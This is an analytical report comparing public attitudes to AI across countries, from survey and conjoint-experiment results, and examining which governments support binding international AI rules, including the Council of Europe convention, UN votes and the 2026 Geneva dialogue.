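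Data from 47 countries can't show that democracy makes people sceptical. No two countries differ only in their political system, and a regression can adjust only for differences that someone has measured. The full model already has 11 explanatory variables, or about one for every four countries, so there is little room to add more. Adjusting for AI literacy may also remove some of the enthusiasm that the model is meant to explain, because people who like AI are more likely to learn about it.

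Kiss and Rosa-García ruled out one kind of reverse causation, the possibility that AI changes democracy scores by strengthening authoritarian governments. They repeated the analysis with scores from 2017, before the AI boom, and got much the same result.

The study suggests several ways in which a political system could shape opinion, but tests none of them. People who are used to officials making decisions without giving reasons may mind less when a computer does the same. They may have learned to defer to authority, or they may defend the institutions they live under because they would otherwise feel permanently aggrieved.

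A country's political system doesn't easily explain why people in some democracies are hopeful about AI. India and Indonesia hold competitive elections and rank among the most hopeful countries in the Ipsos surveys. South Korea is a rich democracy, and South Koreans report little concern about AI in any of the main surveys. Political system also can't explain why Americans are more worried than Germans.

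### Do people in authoritarian states answer freely?

People who live under authoritarian governments may hide their doubts about AI, especially if the state promotes it. Gallup writer Benedict Vigers says people in highly democratic countries are more comfortable criticising their governments, according to Briefly's *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's*. A question about whether AI products are useful is less risky than one about the president, but a cautious person might still not want to test what they can safely say.

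The link between democracy and attitudes to AI does not seem to come from people being afraid to criticise AI to pollsters. If it did, the link should weaken without the most authoritarian countries. When Kiss and Rosa-García repeated their analysis without China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the slope for acceptance became steeper, going from −0.133 to −0.168 without controls and from −0.046 to −0.068 with all of them. They also cite a survey by Pham and colleagues of 4,004 people in eight European democracies, where few people would have had this fear. People in the flawed democracies had a more positive attitude to AI than people in the full ones, although the two groups did not differ in their trust in AI solutions.

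So fear of answering honestly probably doesn't create the general pattern. It could still inflate the figures for particular countries, including China, which matters a great deal for any comparison with the United States. A list experiment could measure the effect. Respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with, and a randomly chosen half get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, such as "AI will do more harm than good". The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit it.

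### Trust in government

Countries where people trust the government to regulate AI also tend to be hopeful about it. In the 2025 Ipsos data that Stanford HAI reports, 81% of people in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The average across countries was 54%, and the United States came last with 31%. Trust could explain why Singapore is hopeful despite being rich, since people who expect officials to deal with dangerous or unfair uses of AI can look forward to its other uses.

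However, trusting the government to regulate AI doesn't stop people from worrying about it. ISCA, Singapore's professional body for accountants, notes that 58% of Singaporeans felt anxious about AI, even though most trusted their government to regulate it.

Being hopeful about AI could also lead people to trust their government to regulate it. Someone who thinks AI is mostly harmless will think regulating it is easy, and may therefore expect the government to manage. Or a third factor could produce both answers, such as general satisfaction with how the country is doing or a habit of agreeing with survey statements. Surveys taken at a single time can't separate these possibilities, but one that followed the same people for several years could show whether changes in trust usually come before changes in hope.

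Distrust might make some people more hopeful about AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) describes two ways trust could affect opinions of AI. In the first, called stewardship, people welcome AI because they trust institutions to govern it. In the second, called substitution, people welcome AI because they distrust institutions and hope machines will do better. For example, a shopkeeper who has to bribe an official for every permit might prefer to deal with software. An earlier study cited in the paper found that distrust of people can increase trust in AI to moderate online content.

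Trust in institutions may make some people more hopeful about AI, while distrust may make others hope that AI will replace those institutions. The World Values Survey data can't separate these two effects, because the survey didn't ask whether people wanted AI to replace particular institutions. When respondents were sorted into 11 groups with similar values and social positions, confidence in institutions helped to distinguish people who favoured AI from people who didn't in only some of the groups. If both effects exist, they could be strong but offset each other, leaving a weak overall link between trust and hope.

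### Culture and attitudes to science

Flanders and Nungsari analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, surveyed from 2024 onwards. The key question was whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and 57% of those who chose an answer said it was good. About 12% of respondents said they had never heard of AI, so the samples extend well beyond enthusiasts.

The belief that science and technology make the world better was the best predictor of a favourable answer about AI, and it was among the leading predictors in every country. This does not explain why some people are more optimistic about science than others.

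Optimism about science is a poor guide to differences between countries. Flanders and Nungsari divided the 24 countries into three groups by their people's values. The religious and traditional group was the most favourable to AI, although its optimism about science was not high. So although this optimism helps to predict which Swedes will like AI, it may explain little about why one country likes AI more than another. Values in general were only moderately useful for predicting attitudes to AI. Across the 11 groups of respondents, the share who thought AI was good ranged from 49% to 62%, and most of the disagreement was between people in the same group.

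In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) studied a more demanding kind of acceptance. They used an online survey of 30,994 people in 35 countries that a Saudi cultural centre ran in the summer of 2023. Respondents said whether they would use an AI companion for daily tasks, talk to a chatbot about a minor mental health problem, let an AI teach their child, or let an AI doctor diagnose them. They were most willing to accept the companion and least willing to accept the doctor.

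Trust in information found online was the strongest predictor for all four roles. Optimism about one's own future and satisfaction with life had smaller effects. After Yankouskaya and colleagues adjusted for these and other personal factors, including anxiety and loneliness, countries still differed by nearly 30 percentage points. The remaining differences could reflect culture, as well as other differences between countries that the study did not measure, such as income and political system. Differences in who answers online surveys could also contribute.

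Dong, Conway and colleagues propose a more specific cultural theory in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*. They asked 10,000 people, 500 in each country, about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Respondents said which psychological traits each job requires and how far AI could have them. According to the Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace*, the main finding is that fear is linked to a mismatch between the traits people think a job requires and those they think AI could have. For example, someone who thinks a judge needs a sense of fairness, and that a machine can't have one, is more likely to fear an AI judge.

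Dong and colleagues could predict differences in national levels of fear from what people in each country expect of an occupation and what they think AI can do. Their theory explains fears about particular jobs better than it explains general hope, because most people who tell Ipsos that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks are probably not thinking about AI in specific jobs, such as the priesthood.

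Broad labels for national cultures explain these differences less well. Across the 42 countries with a measure of individualism, Kiss and Rosa-García found that people in more individualist countries were less accepting of AI, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for demographics, income and AI literacy. Simple cultural explanations don't fit East Asia well either. South Koreans worry little about AI in general, yet in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, 61% of them expected AI to weaken personal relationships, the highest share of the eight countries.

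### Official messages and the media

Governments may also persuade some people to be optimistic by having officials and state media present AI for years as the way to national prosperity. China is the most likely example, but the evidence is indirect. None of the surveys above measured how much official messaging about AI people had seen, and they can't separate its effect from that of China's rapid growth. Developing countries were already more hopeful by 2020, so later campaigns can't have created the divide, though they may have maintained it.

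Britain and the United States show that government enthusiasm isn't enough to make the public optimistic about AI. The Economics Observatory notes that both Labour and Conservative governments have courted AI development, but the British public remains gloomy. The American government promotes AI at least as strongly, yet Americans are among the most worried people in the world about it. Official messages may persuade people only when they trust the government. That would fit Singapore and the United States, at opposite ends of the Ipsos trust ranking, but two countries are far too few to establish it. The press may also influence opinion more than the government does where it is free to dwell on lost jobs and deepfakes. An experiment could test this by showing randomly chosen people in several countries either official messages about AI or critical news reports, and then measuring their optimism.

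### Causes that could also shape policy

Besides income, political system is the most important confounder when comparing public optimism about AI with governments' positions on international rules. People in less democratic countries tend to be more hopeful about AI, and authoritarian governments may dislike outside inspection of any kind. Public optimism and government opposition to inspection could therefore occur together even if public opinion had no effect on policy.

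A confounder's effect could easily be larger than the one under investigation. Suppose that income has a correlation of 0.5 with both public optimism and the government's position, and that optimism itself has no influence on the position. In a simple linear model, optimism and position would still have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, about twice the 0.13 that the three-link chain from mood to policy would produce. A fair test therefore has to compare countries with similar incomes and political systems.

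If official messaging makes people hopeful, the problem is different, because the government's position would be a cause of the public mood. Comparing similar countries would not remove this effect. It would help to check whether the public was already hopeful before its government took a position on international rules. Trust raises the same difficulty to a lesser degree, since it depends partly on what the government has done about AI. Beliefs about whether a machine can be fair or kind are less likely to affect foreign policy directly, although ministers may share these beliefs because they grew up in the same culture.

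## Do hopeful publics want fewer rules?

The Chinese public is hopeful about AI, but it supports regulating AI more strongly than the publics of the six other countries studied by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, the two political scientists surveyed 14,239 adults through online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated the statement that AI requires regulation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). After China, agreement was highest in the United Kingdom and then the United States. It was lowest in India, where the public is also hopeful.

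It is easy to agree that a powerful technology requires regulation, and the statement doesn't specify what the rules would be for or who would write them. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore built the survey around a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between proposals with randomly varied features. Respondents' choices show how much each feature matters to them.

### A choice between two proposals

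One pair of proposals looked like this:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the regulation | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

Someone who picks the first proposal may care about safety, trust governments more than companies, or want their own country to decide, and a single choice can't show which. But the three features varied independently across pairs, so safety appeared equally often with governments and companies, and with national and international rules. If people choose the safety proposals more often across thousands of pairs, safety must be the reason.

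Each respondent made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set, they read a short text on both the benefits and the risks of AI in that area.

Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12.5 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They preferred governments to firms, and international to national rules, by only 2.9 points each. These figures slightly understate the preferences because in three out of seven pairs, for example, both proposals had the same purpose, so the choice could not show a preference for safety or innovation. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people chose safety about 61% of the time. They chose international rules over national ones about 53% of the time.

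### Seven countries compared

The table lists the most hopeful country first. The first column of figures comes from the 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, in which Gillespie and colleagues asked people to weigh AI's benefits against its risks on a seven-point scale. Scores above 4 mean that, on balance, people saw more benefit than risk. The other columns show Lundgren and Tallberg's results, with the last three in percentage points.

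| Country | Benefits versus risks | AI requires regulation | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.1 | 5.59 | +1.3 | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| India | 4.6 | 4.77 | +3.0 | +1.6 | +5.4 |
| South Africa | 4.4 | 5.07 | +14.2 | −3.0 | +7.0 |
| Brazil | 4.3 | 5.28 | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| Germany | 3.9 | 5.30 | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
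| United Kingdom | 3.9 | 5.54 | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | 3.7 | 5.40 | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 |

On average, respondents in all seven countries favor regulating AI. Across the seven, hope about AI has almost no correlation with support for regulation (−0.13). When China is excluded, the correlation is −0.86, meaning that among the other six countries, the more hopeful publics tend to support regulation less strongly.

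China's first place is also less certain than it looks. Chinese respondents rated every proposal in the experiment higher than others did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to a different way of using rating scales. When the researchers adjusted for age, education, income and attitudes, Chinese support for regulation went from slightly above British support to 0.3 points below it.

A forced choice avoids this problem because respondents can't rate both proposals highly. The more hopeful a country is, the weaker its preference for safety over innovation tends to be (correlation −0.89, p < 0.01). The British and the Germans prefer safety by a wide margin. In India and China, the preference for safety is so small that it narrowly misses statistical significance.

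This helps explain how the Chinese public can be both very hopeful about AI and strongly in favour of regulating it. In this experiment, a regulation's purpose could be to promote innovation. Chinese respondents hardly minded what the purpose was, but they preferred governments to firms by a wider margin than any other public did. Many of them may think of regulation as the state steering AI rather than holding it back.

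There is some evidence that hopeful publics want fewer restraints, but a comparison of seven countries can't show that hope is the reason. The three countries with the strongest preference for safety are also the three richest, so wealth may explain some of the pattern. South Africa and Brazil are about equally hopeful, yet the preference for safety is one and a half times as strong in South Africa.

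The Indian figures are the least certain. Only about 5% of the Indian sample, or roughly 107 people, had little schooling, so the researchers weighted their answers heavily to represent a much larger part of the population. The most heavily weighted respondent counted as much as 17 average ones. More than half of the Indian respondents also failed a check that told them to select only "Radio" and "TikTok" from a list of news sources. Random clicking makes every preference look weaker, but it can't explain the gap between India and Britain. Even if everyone who failed the check had clicked at random, the preference for safety among the rest would be only about 6 points in India, compared with 36 in Britain on the same assumption.

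### Hopeful people and hopeful countries

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who saw AI as a risk preferred safety over innovation more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity. So did people who found its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly.

The pattern for regulation in general is less clear. Among people of similar age, education and income in the same country, those who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the regulation scale than those who saw it as an opportunity. But those who saw it as neither scored lowest, 0.21 points below the opportunity group. People who expect little benefit or harm from AI may see no reason to regulate it.

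A pattern among individuals need not hold among groups, and assuming that it must is called the atomistic fallacy. Even if hopeful people want less regulation than worried people, a country full of hopeful people may not want less than a country full of worried ones.

Suppose that 80% of people in one country are hopeful about AI and the rest are worried. If 70% of the hopeful and 90% of the worried want strict rules, overall support is 74%. In a second country, only 40% are hopeful, and 50% of the hopeful and 70% of the worried want strict rules, so overall support is 62%. Support is 20 percentage points higher among the worried in both countries, yet it is higher overall in the more hopeful country. Something other than hope, such as experience of badly run companies, raises support for rules in both groups there.

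Differences between countries in support for regulation are too large for individual opinions of AI to explain. Based on Lundgren and Tallberg's estimate, if 30% of a country's people switched from seeing AI as an opportunity to seeing it as a risk, its average support for regulation would rise by about 0.19 points. India's average is 0.77 points below Britain's, and most of that gap remains after the researchers adjust for individual characteristics, including opinions of AI.

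Mixing differences between countries with differences between people can mislead, as the findings on income show. Gillespie and colleagues found that only 54% of people with high incomes thought AI regulation was needed, compared with 72% to 75% of people in other income groups. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes were 0.62 points more in favour of regulation. The surveys measured income differently, but the contradiction may have more to do with the first result pooling people from 47 countries. If those who call themselves well off are concentrated in countries where few people want regulation, income will appear to reduce support even if it has no such effect within any country. Lundgren and Tallberg avoided this distortion by comparing people with others in their own country.

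People who worry about AI don't always want restraint. In a nine-country survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, as were those who saw more benefit.

Explaining what governments do requires comparing countries, because a government answers to its whole public. The finding that worried individuals want more safety can't replace that comparison.

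### Satisfaction with existing rules

The Melbourne survey covers many more countries, and its results for general support are similar. 70% of people said AI regulation was needed, 17% said it was not and the rest were unsure. India was the only country without a majority in favour, at 48%. The next lowest figure was 57% in the United Arab Emirates, and the highest was 86% in Finland. A habit of agreeing with survey statements would have raised India's figure, so it can't explain why India came last.

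People in hopeful countries may want less new regulation because they think they already have enough. Gillespie and colleagues asked whether current laws and safeguards made AI use safe. In emerging economies, 55% thought so, compared with 37% in advanced ones. Large majorities were satisfied in only six countries: China, Egypt, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Across the 47 countries, average satisfaction with safeguards had a correlation of 0.91 with the average score for benefits versus risks.

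Such a close match suggests that the two questions partly measure the same thing, a general confidence that AI is being managed well. As with trust in government, the match doesn't show which attitude comes first.

A public can be content with its rules without objecting to rules on principle, but some hopeful publics do object. Majorities in Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said there was already too much regulation of AI. In emerging economies as a whole, 38% agreed and 32% disagreed, while in advanced economies only 20% agreed. But China and Nigeria, which had the highest scores for benefits over risks, are not among those four countries. A Nigerian who thinks the present safeguards work has no obvious reason to want them removed.

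Individuals' satisfaction with existing rules also matters. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023 using a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers help to predict which others. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on people's opinions of the European Union's planned AI law and on which parties they intended to vote for. Lundgren and Tallberg, by contrast, found that left-right ideology made no difference to support for regulation. But they measured ideology through questions about income equality, public ownership and the welfare state, and a voter's party may matter for other reasons.

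Only 17% of respondents in the Melbourne survey were aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. Most of those who call their country's safeguards adequate must therefore be judging the people in charge, or how things have gone so far.

### National rules or international ones

India is a clear counterexample to the second link in the hypothesis, that people who want fewer rules at home also want fewer international ones. It had the lowest support for regulation in both surveys, yet Indians preferred international rules to national ones by 5.4 points, a wider margin than in Britain or Germany. Brazilians and South Africans, who are also fairly hopeful, preferred international rules too.

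The exceptions are the two leading AI powers. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules by 4 points. These two publics are at opposite ends of the scale of hope, so they don't have optimism in common. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position, as they do in trade and environmental politics. People in a leading country have more to lose from shared rules, while those in a country that imports its AI have little say over it without them. Two countries are too few to confirm this explanation, but it fits the results better than optimism does.

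What people think of AI seems to matter little to whether they prefer national or international rules. Perceived risk changed how strongly respondents preferred safety, but had much less effect on this choice. Their attitude to sovereignty mattered more. Those who agreed that their country should work with others to solve global problems, even if this reduced its national sovereignty, clearly preferred international rules for AI, while those who disagreed had almost no preference. The preference for international rules was about the same whether a proposal aimed at safety or at innovation, so there was no sign that people wanted safety rules in particular to be international.

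Willingness to cooperate is common, which is encouraging for supporters of international rules. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025), a poll of 36,405 adults in 34 countries, found that most people want nations to work together on common threats even if it means compromising on some national interests. The poll was not about AI, but similar attitudes predicted people's choices in the AI experiment.

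The preference for international rules is mild even where it exists. In the Melbourne survey, 76% of people said international law and regulation should govern AI, and support was at least 60% in every country. But respondents could endorse several kinds of regulator, and 69% also chose their national government or existing regulators. At least 12% of Indians must have supported international regulation without agreeing that AI needs regulation. Some may have meant that any rules should be international, and others probably agreed with any statement that sounded sensible.

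The Chinese public prefers national rules only slightly, and neither it nor the American public is firmly against international ones. Lundgren and Tallberg estimate that Chinese respondents would choose a proposal for international safety rules made by governments about 54% of the time, compared with about 58% for the same proposal at the national level. Americans would choose the international version about 60% of the time.

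### Trust in whoever makes the rules

A person may like the idea of international rules but distrust the countries likely to write them. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, the Pew Research Center found that a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China (*Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*). People trusted their own country slightly more than the European Union, with a median of 55% (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*).

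Low trust in the two leading powers could hinder any agreement they dominate. Only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese trusted China to regulate AI effectively, but in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China than distrusted it. The European Union has a good reputation, but not everywhere. In Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, about a third of people or fewer trusted it to regulate AI, although Lundgren and Tallberg found that Brazilians favoured international rules.

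People who are more excited than concerned about AI are more likely to trust outside regulators. In Greece, 62% of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 30% of people who were more concerned than excited. In Brazil, 58% of the mainly excited trusted the United States to do so, compared with 30% of the mainly concerned. Even trust in China followed this pattern in 15 countries, including Mexico, where the figures were 56% and 32%.

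These results don't support the idea that enthusiasts see foreign regulators as a threat to progress, though trusting a regulator doesn't mean wanting it to act. A hopeful person may trust the European Union because she expects it to have little to do.

Trust in one's own country to regulate AI varied even more, from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, where 71% had a lot of trust. The Indian figure is weak evidence of views on AI policy. Only 46% of Indians in the same survey had heard even a little about AI, so at least 43% trusted India to regulate it without having said they had heard of it. They were presumably expressing confidence in India or its government. Consistent with this, Poushter and colleagues found that supporters of the governing party were more trusting in most countries.

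### How the wording decides the winner

Whether people favor safety over innovation depends on the options they are given. In a survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) asked 21,000 adults in 21 countries to choose between fostering scientific advances through AI innovation and protecting affected industries through AI regulation. 58% chose innovation and 41% chose regulation, whereas in the conjoint experiment safety beat innovation by 61% to 39%.

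The two samples share six countries, and both came mostly from online panels, so the wording is the most likely reason for the reversal. Google asked people to weigh scientific progress against the interests of industries, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked them to weigh people's safety against technological innovation. Many people would sacrifice a threatened industry for a new medicine, but not their own safety for a better chatbot. Google has an interest in results that favour innovation, and its question makes innovation about as attractive as possible, but the other survey's option of "people's safety against AI harms" is also hard to reject.

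Neither question mentions the drawbacks a rule could have for respondents. A cap on the most powerful AI systems might delay a treatment for a sick relative or leave a country behind its rivals, and somebody who favours safety in the abstract might change their mind on hearing this. Respondents' limited knowledge of AI is another weakness. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked three simple questions, such as whether unlocking a phone by face recognition is an application of AI, only 23% of respondents answered all three correctly.

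Many of the preferences are probably not firmly held as a result. The preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger in the third set of choices than in the first, a shift almost as large as the preference itself. People seem to have formed their opinions partly while answering the survey.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) paired most of its policy options with the strongest objection to each, which makes agreement less automatic. American voters still preferred required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban. This makes it less likely that Americans support regulation only because they haven't considered the drawbacks, but it doesn't show how Indians or Nigerians would respond to the same objections.

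### Few polls ask about binding limits

None of these international surveys included a question about a treaty that bans or limits certain AI systems. "International level" could mean a voluntary code, and a regulation to strengthen safety might only require companies to test their products. A respondent could favour both and still oppose a limit on the most powerful models.

Polls about an AI treaty or a ban on superintelligence come mainly from the United States. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* (archived August 2025), an index of published polls, listed questions about each from only one country, compared with ten countries for international AI governance in general. Agreement averaged about 60% for the treaty and 63% for the ban. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, reports in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for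 a prohibition* that 64% of the Americans it polled said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

The closest thing to an international comparison is a poll for Politico in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* (2026) reports that between 45% and 51% of people in each country thought AI had gone far enough and should slow down, while between 31% and 40% wanted more powerful models for the benefits they could bring. The results differed little between countries, which is not surprising because all six are Western. Pollsters would have to ask the same question in places such as China, India and Indonesia to find out whether hopeful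 publics are more opposed to slowing AI down.

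## Which governments back binding rules on civilian AI, and which refuse?

Few governments have asked for binding limits on the most advanced civilian AI. In July 2026, delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva for the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). None of the 56 speakers at the governmental plenary proposed a cap on how powerful a civilian model may become.

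Governments disagree more openly about weaker measures. Twenty states and the European Union have signed a treaty on AI and human rights. Most governments accept a UN panel that writes scientific reports on AI, but the United States objects to it.

### A human rights treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Parties to the treaty must ensure that their public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These duties apply from a system's design to its decommissioning, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Other chapters cover legal remedies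 and risk management, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

Article 16 of the convention requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on AI uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but the convention itself doesn't ban or cap any AI system.

The convention has wide exemptions. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. The convention would therefore usually not cover a company training a more powerful model until the company released it.

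Governments also choose whether to apply the convention's main obligations directly to private companies in general or take "other appropriate measures" that fit its purpose. The choice matters because companies build nearly all of the most advanced AI. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three declarations. Norway will apply the obligations to companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the European Union will rely on its own AI Act.

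The convention does not bind anyone yet, because it enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. By late October 2026 only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May, and the EU is not a member of the Council. The European Parliament had approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even if four Council members ratified in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

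### Who could sign, and who did

Some of the governments that haven't signed the convention aren't yet eligible to, so their missing signatures don't mean they refused. According to the Council of Europe, the convention opens to the whole world only after it enters into force. Until then, only the Council's members, the European Union and the other states that helped draft it can sign. That excludes China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and all of Africa.

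The signatures are more informative about the governments that could choose whether to sign. Of the Council of Europe's 46 members, 15 have signed individually and another 27 belong to the European Union, which has signed for matters within its powers. Only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey are in neither group.

Support is weaker outside the Council. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* lists 11 non-member states that took part in the drafting. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed, while Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. Uruguay is the only one of the five Latin American participants to sign.

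The United States signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, under President Joe Biden, and the Dutch database still lists it as a signatory. The listing is poor evidence of the current government's position, because signatures tend to stay on treaty lists even after a government disowns them. The UN still lists the American signature on the statute of the International Criminal Court, more than 20 years after the United States announced that it would not join. A country that has signed but not ratified a treaty must not defeat its purpose, but has no duty to carry it out. President Trump opposes global AI rules, so ratification is very unlikely while he is in office.

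The governments that support the convention therefore fall between binding limits and voluntary rules on the four-step scale. A government could meet all its obligations under the convention while its companies built ever more powerful models.

### Resolutions and votes at the United Nations

The United States used to lead on AI at the UN. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and that July it adopted a Chinese one on building AI capacity in poorer countries. Both passed without a vote, and neither is binding. In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation in which they committed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

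The Assembly created both bodies in August 2025 to promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. By then the American position had changed. At a Security Council debate the day before the dialogue launched that September, the United States opposed all multilateral AI governance initiatives, CSIS reports.

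On 12 February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the panel's 40 members, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

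Voting against the panel shows that a government rejects even an advisory body, but a vote in favour doesn't show whether a government supports limits or mainly wants training and computers. The panel has no regulatory power. Tanner and colleagues report that its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise its evidence. China voted for the panel and asked it to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Britain also voted for it, but spoke mostly about its independence and scientific rigour.

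Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated, saying that he managed a leading state-owned bank. Its abstention therefore reflects the war with Russia, and a researcher who coded it as doubt about AI governance would be mistaken.

### What governments asked for in Geneva

The speeches at the Geneva dialogue are more informative than the votes because each government chose its own subject. The UN published automatic transcripts of the two days as *Setting the Scene* and *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. None of the 56 speeches mentioned limits. This is better evidence that limits are not a priority than one government's silence would be, since most speakers had only three minutes.

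About half a dozen speakers raised the possibility of international rules that might be binding:

- Prime Minister Russell Dlamini of Eswatini went furthest. He said that voluntary principles were not enough and asked for frameworks that authorities could enforce across borders. He also said that AI systems must not determine their own growth outside human authority, which comes close to a limit on AI that improves itself.
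- Prime Minister Luc Frieden of Luxembourg said that governments must be prepared to establish binding rules wherever voluntary principles fall short. He had just given the military use of AI as his example, so it is unclear how far he meant civilian systems.
- Georgia's president called for an international legal architecture to balance concentrated power.
- Algeria wanted a "just, responsible global agreement".
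- Mali wanted clear international rules that protect the rights of developing countries, including their rights over data.
- Bahrain said that it was leading exploratory work, with the intergovernmental Digital Cooperation Organization, on a study for a global AI treaty initiative.

None of these countries is home to a leading AI developer, and their proposals are vague about what a treaty would forbid. Only Bahrain's proposal mentions work in progress, and that work is exploring whether to begin a study, a much earlier step than negotiating a treaty. Bahrain also wants its initiative to respect national policy priorities, which could mean few firm obligations.

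The European Union asked for no new treaty. In its full statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it warned of a race to the bottom in which developers pursue technological advances "at any cost". It proposed independent science, information-sharing and lessons from Europe's own laws as remedies. The Dutch minister said that making national frameworks work together "does not mean one rulebook for the world". Germany announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems, and Britain said that the UN should help countries put existing principles into practice.

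The American representative, Katie Strickland, said that only voluntary cooperation between government and industry was agile enough to meet new AI security challenges without stifling innovation. This matches American domestic policy. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 executive order that allows developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

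### The demand for capacity

Most developing countries spoke about what they lack. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, Uruguay called AI "first and foremost a development issue". The bloc wants capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation, with voluntary funding for infrastructure and skills. Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported a proposed Global Fund for AI. Malawi's minister said his country was expected to meet the same high standards as others without the same resources, and had to choose between accepting unacceptable risks and being left behind.

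Indonesia's minister called for "capacity before compliance". She rejected uniform global rules as unrealistic and unfair, but wanted human rights and human oversight to be central to AI governance. India supported common principles on oversight, rights and misuse, but said Global South countries could participate meaningfully only once they had closed their capacity gaps. Kenya wanted affordable computing power and a common baseline for safety.

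These governments resist having to comply with rules that others wrote for systems that others own, but they don't oppose rules in general. Their speeches often mention safety, and several describe domestic AI laws or strategies. Most of these governments therefore fall between voluntary rules and sharing on the scale, with Indonesia closer to sharing alone.

Africa's common position is similar. Rwanda's minister told the dialogue that 49 African countries, the African Union and the Smart Africa alliance had adopted the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali the year before. She presented it as part of an effort to harmonise regulations, so that African companies don't face different rules in every market. Shared rules would make AI easier to sell across borders, which is different from limiting it.

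The dialogue's co-chairs later published a summary of four areas where governments seemed to be converging, none of which is a binding limit. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them as AI's promise for development, gaps in capacity, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation.

### The call for red lines

The most prominent request for limits came from outside government. In September 2025, scientists, Nobel laureates, former politicians and others asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning AI uses and behaviours too dangerous to permit anywhere.

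IISD (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of his four priorities in Geneva, along with safety, capacity and transparency. The governments in the plenary did not repeat the phrase, but a speaker from the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, urged governments not to be afraid of red lines. The dialogue's next session is in New York in May 2027, five months after the deadline.

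### Summit declarations

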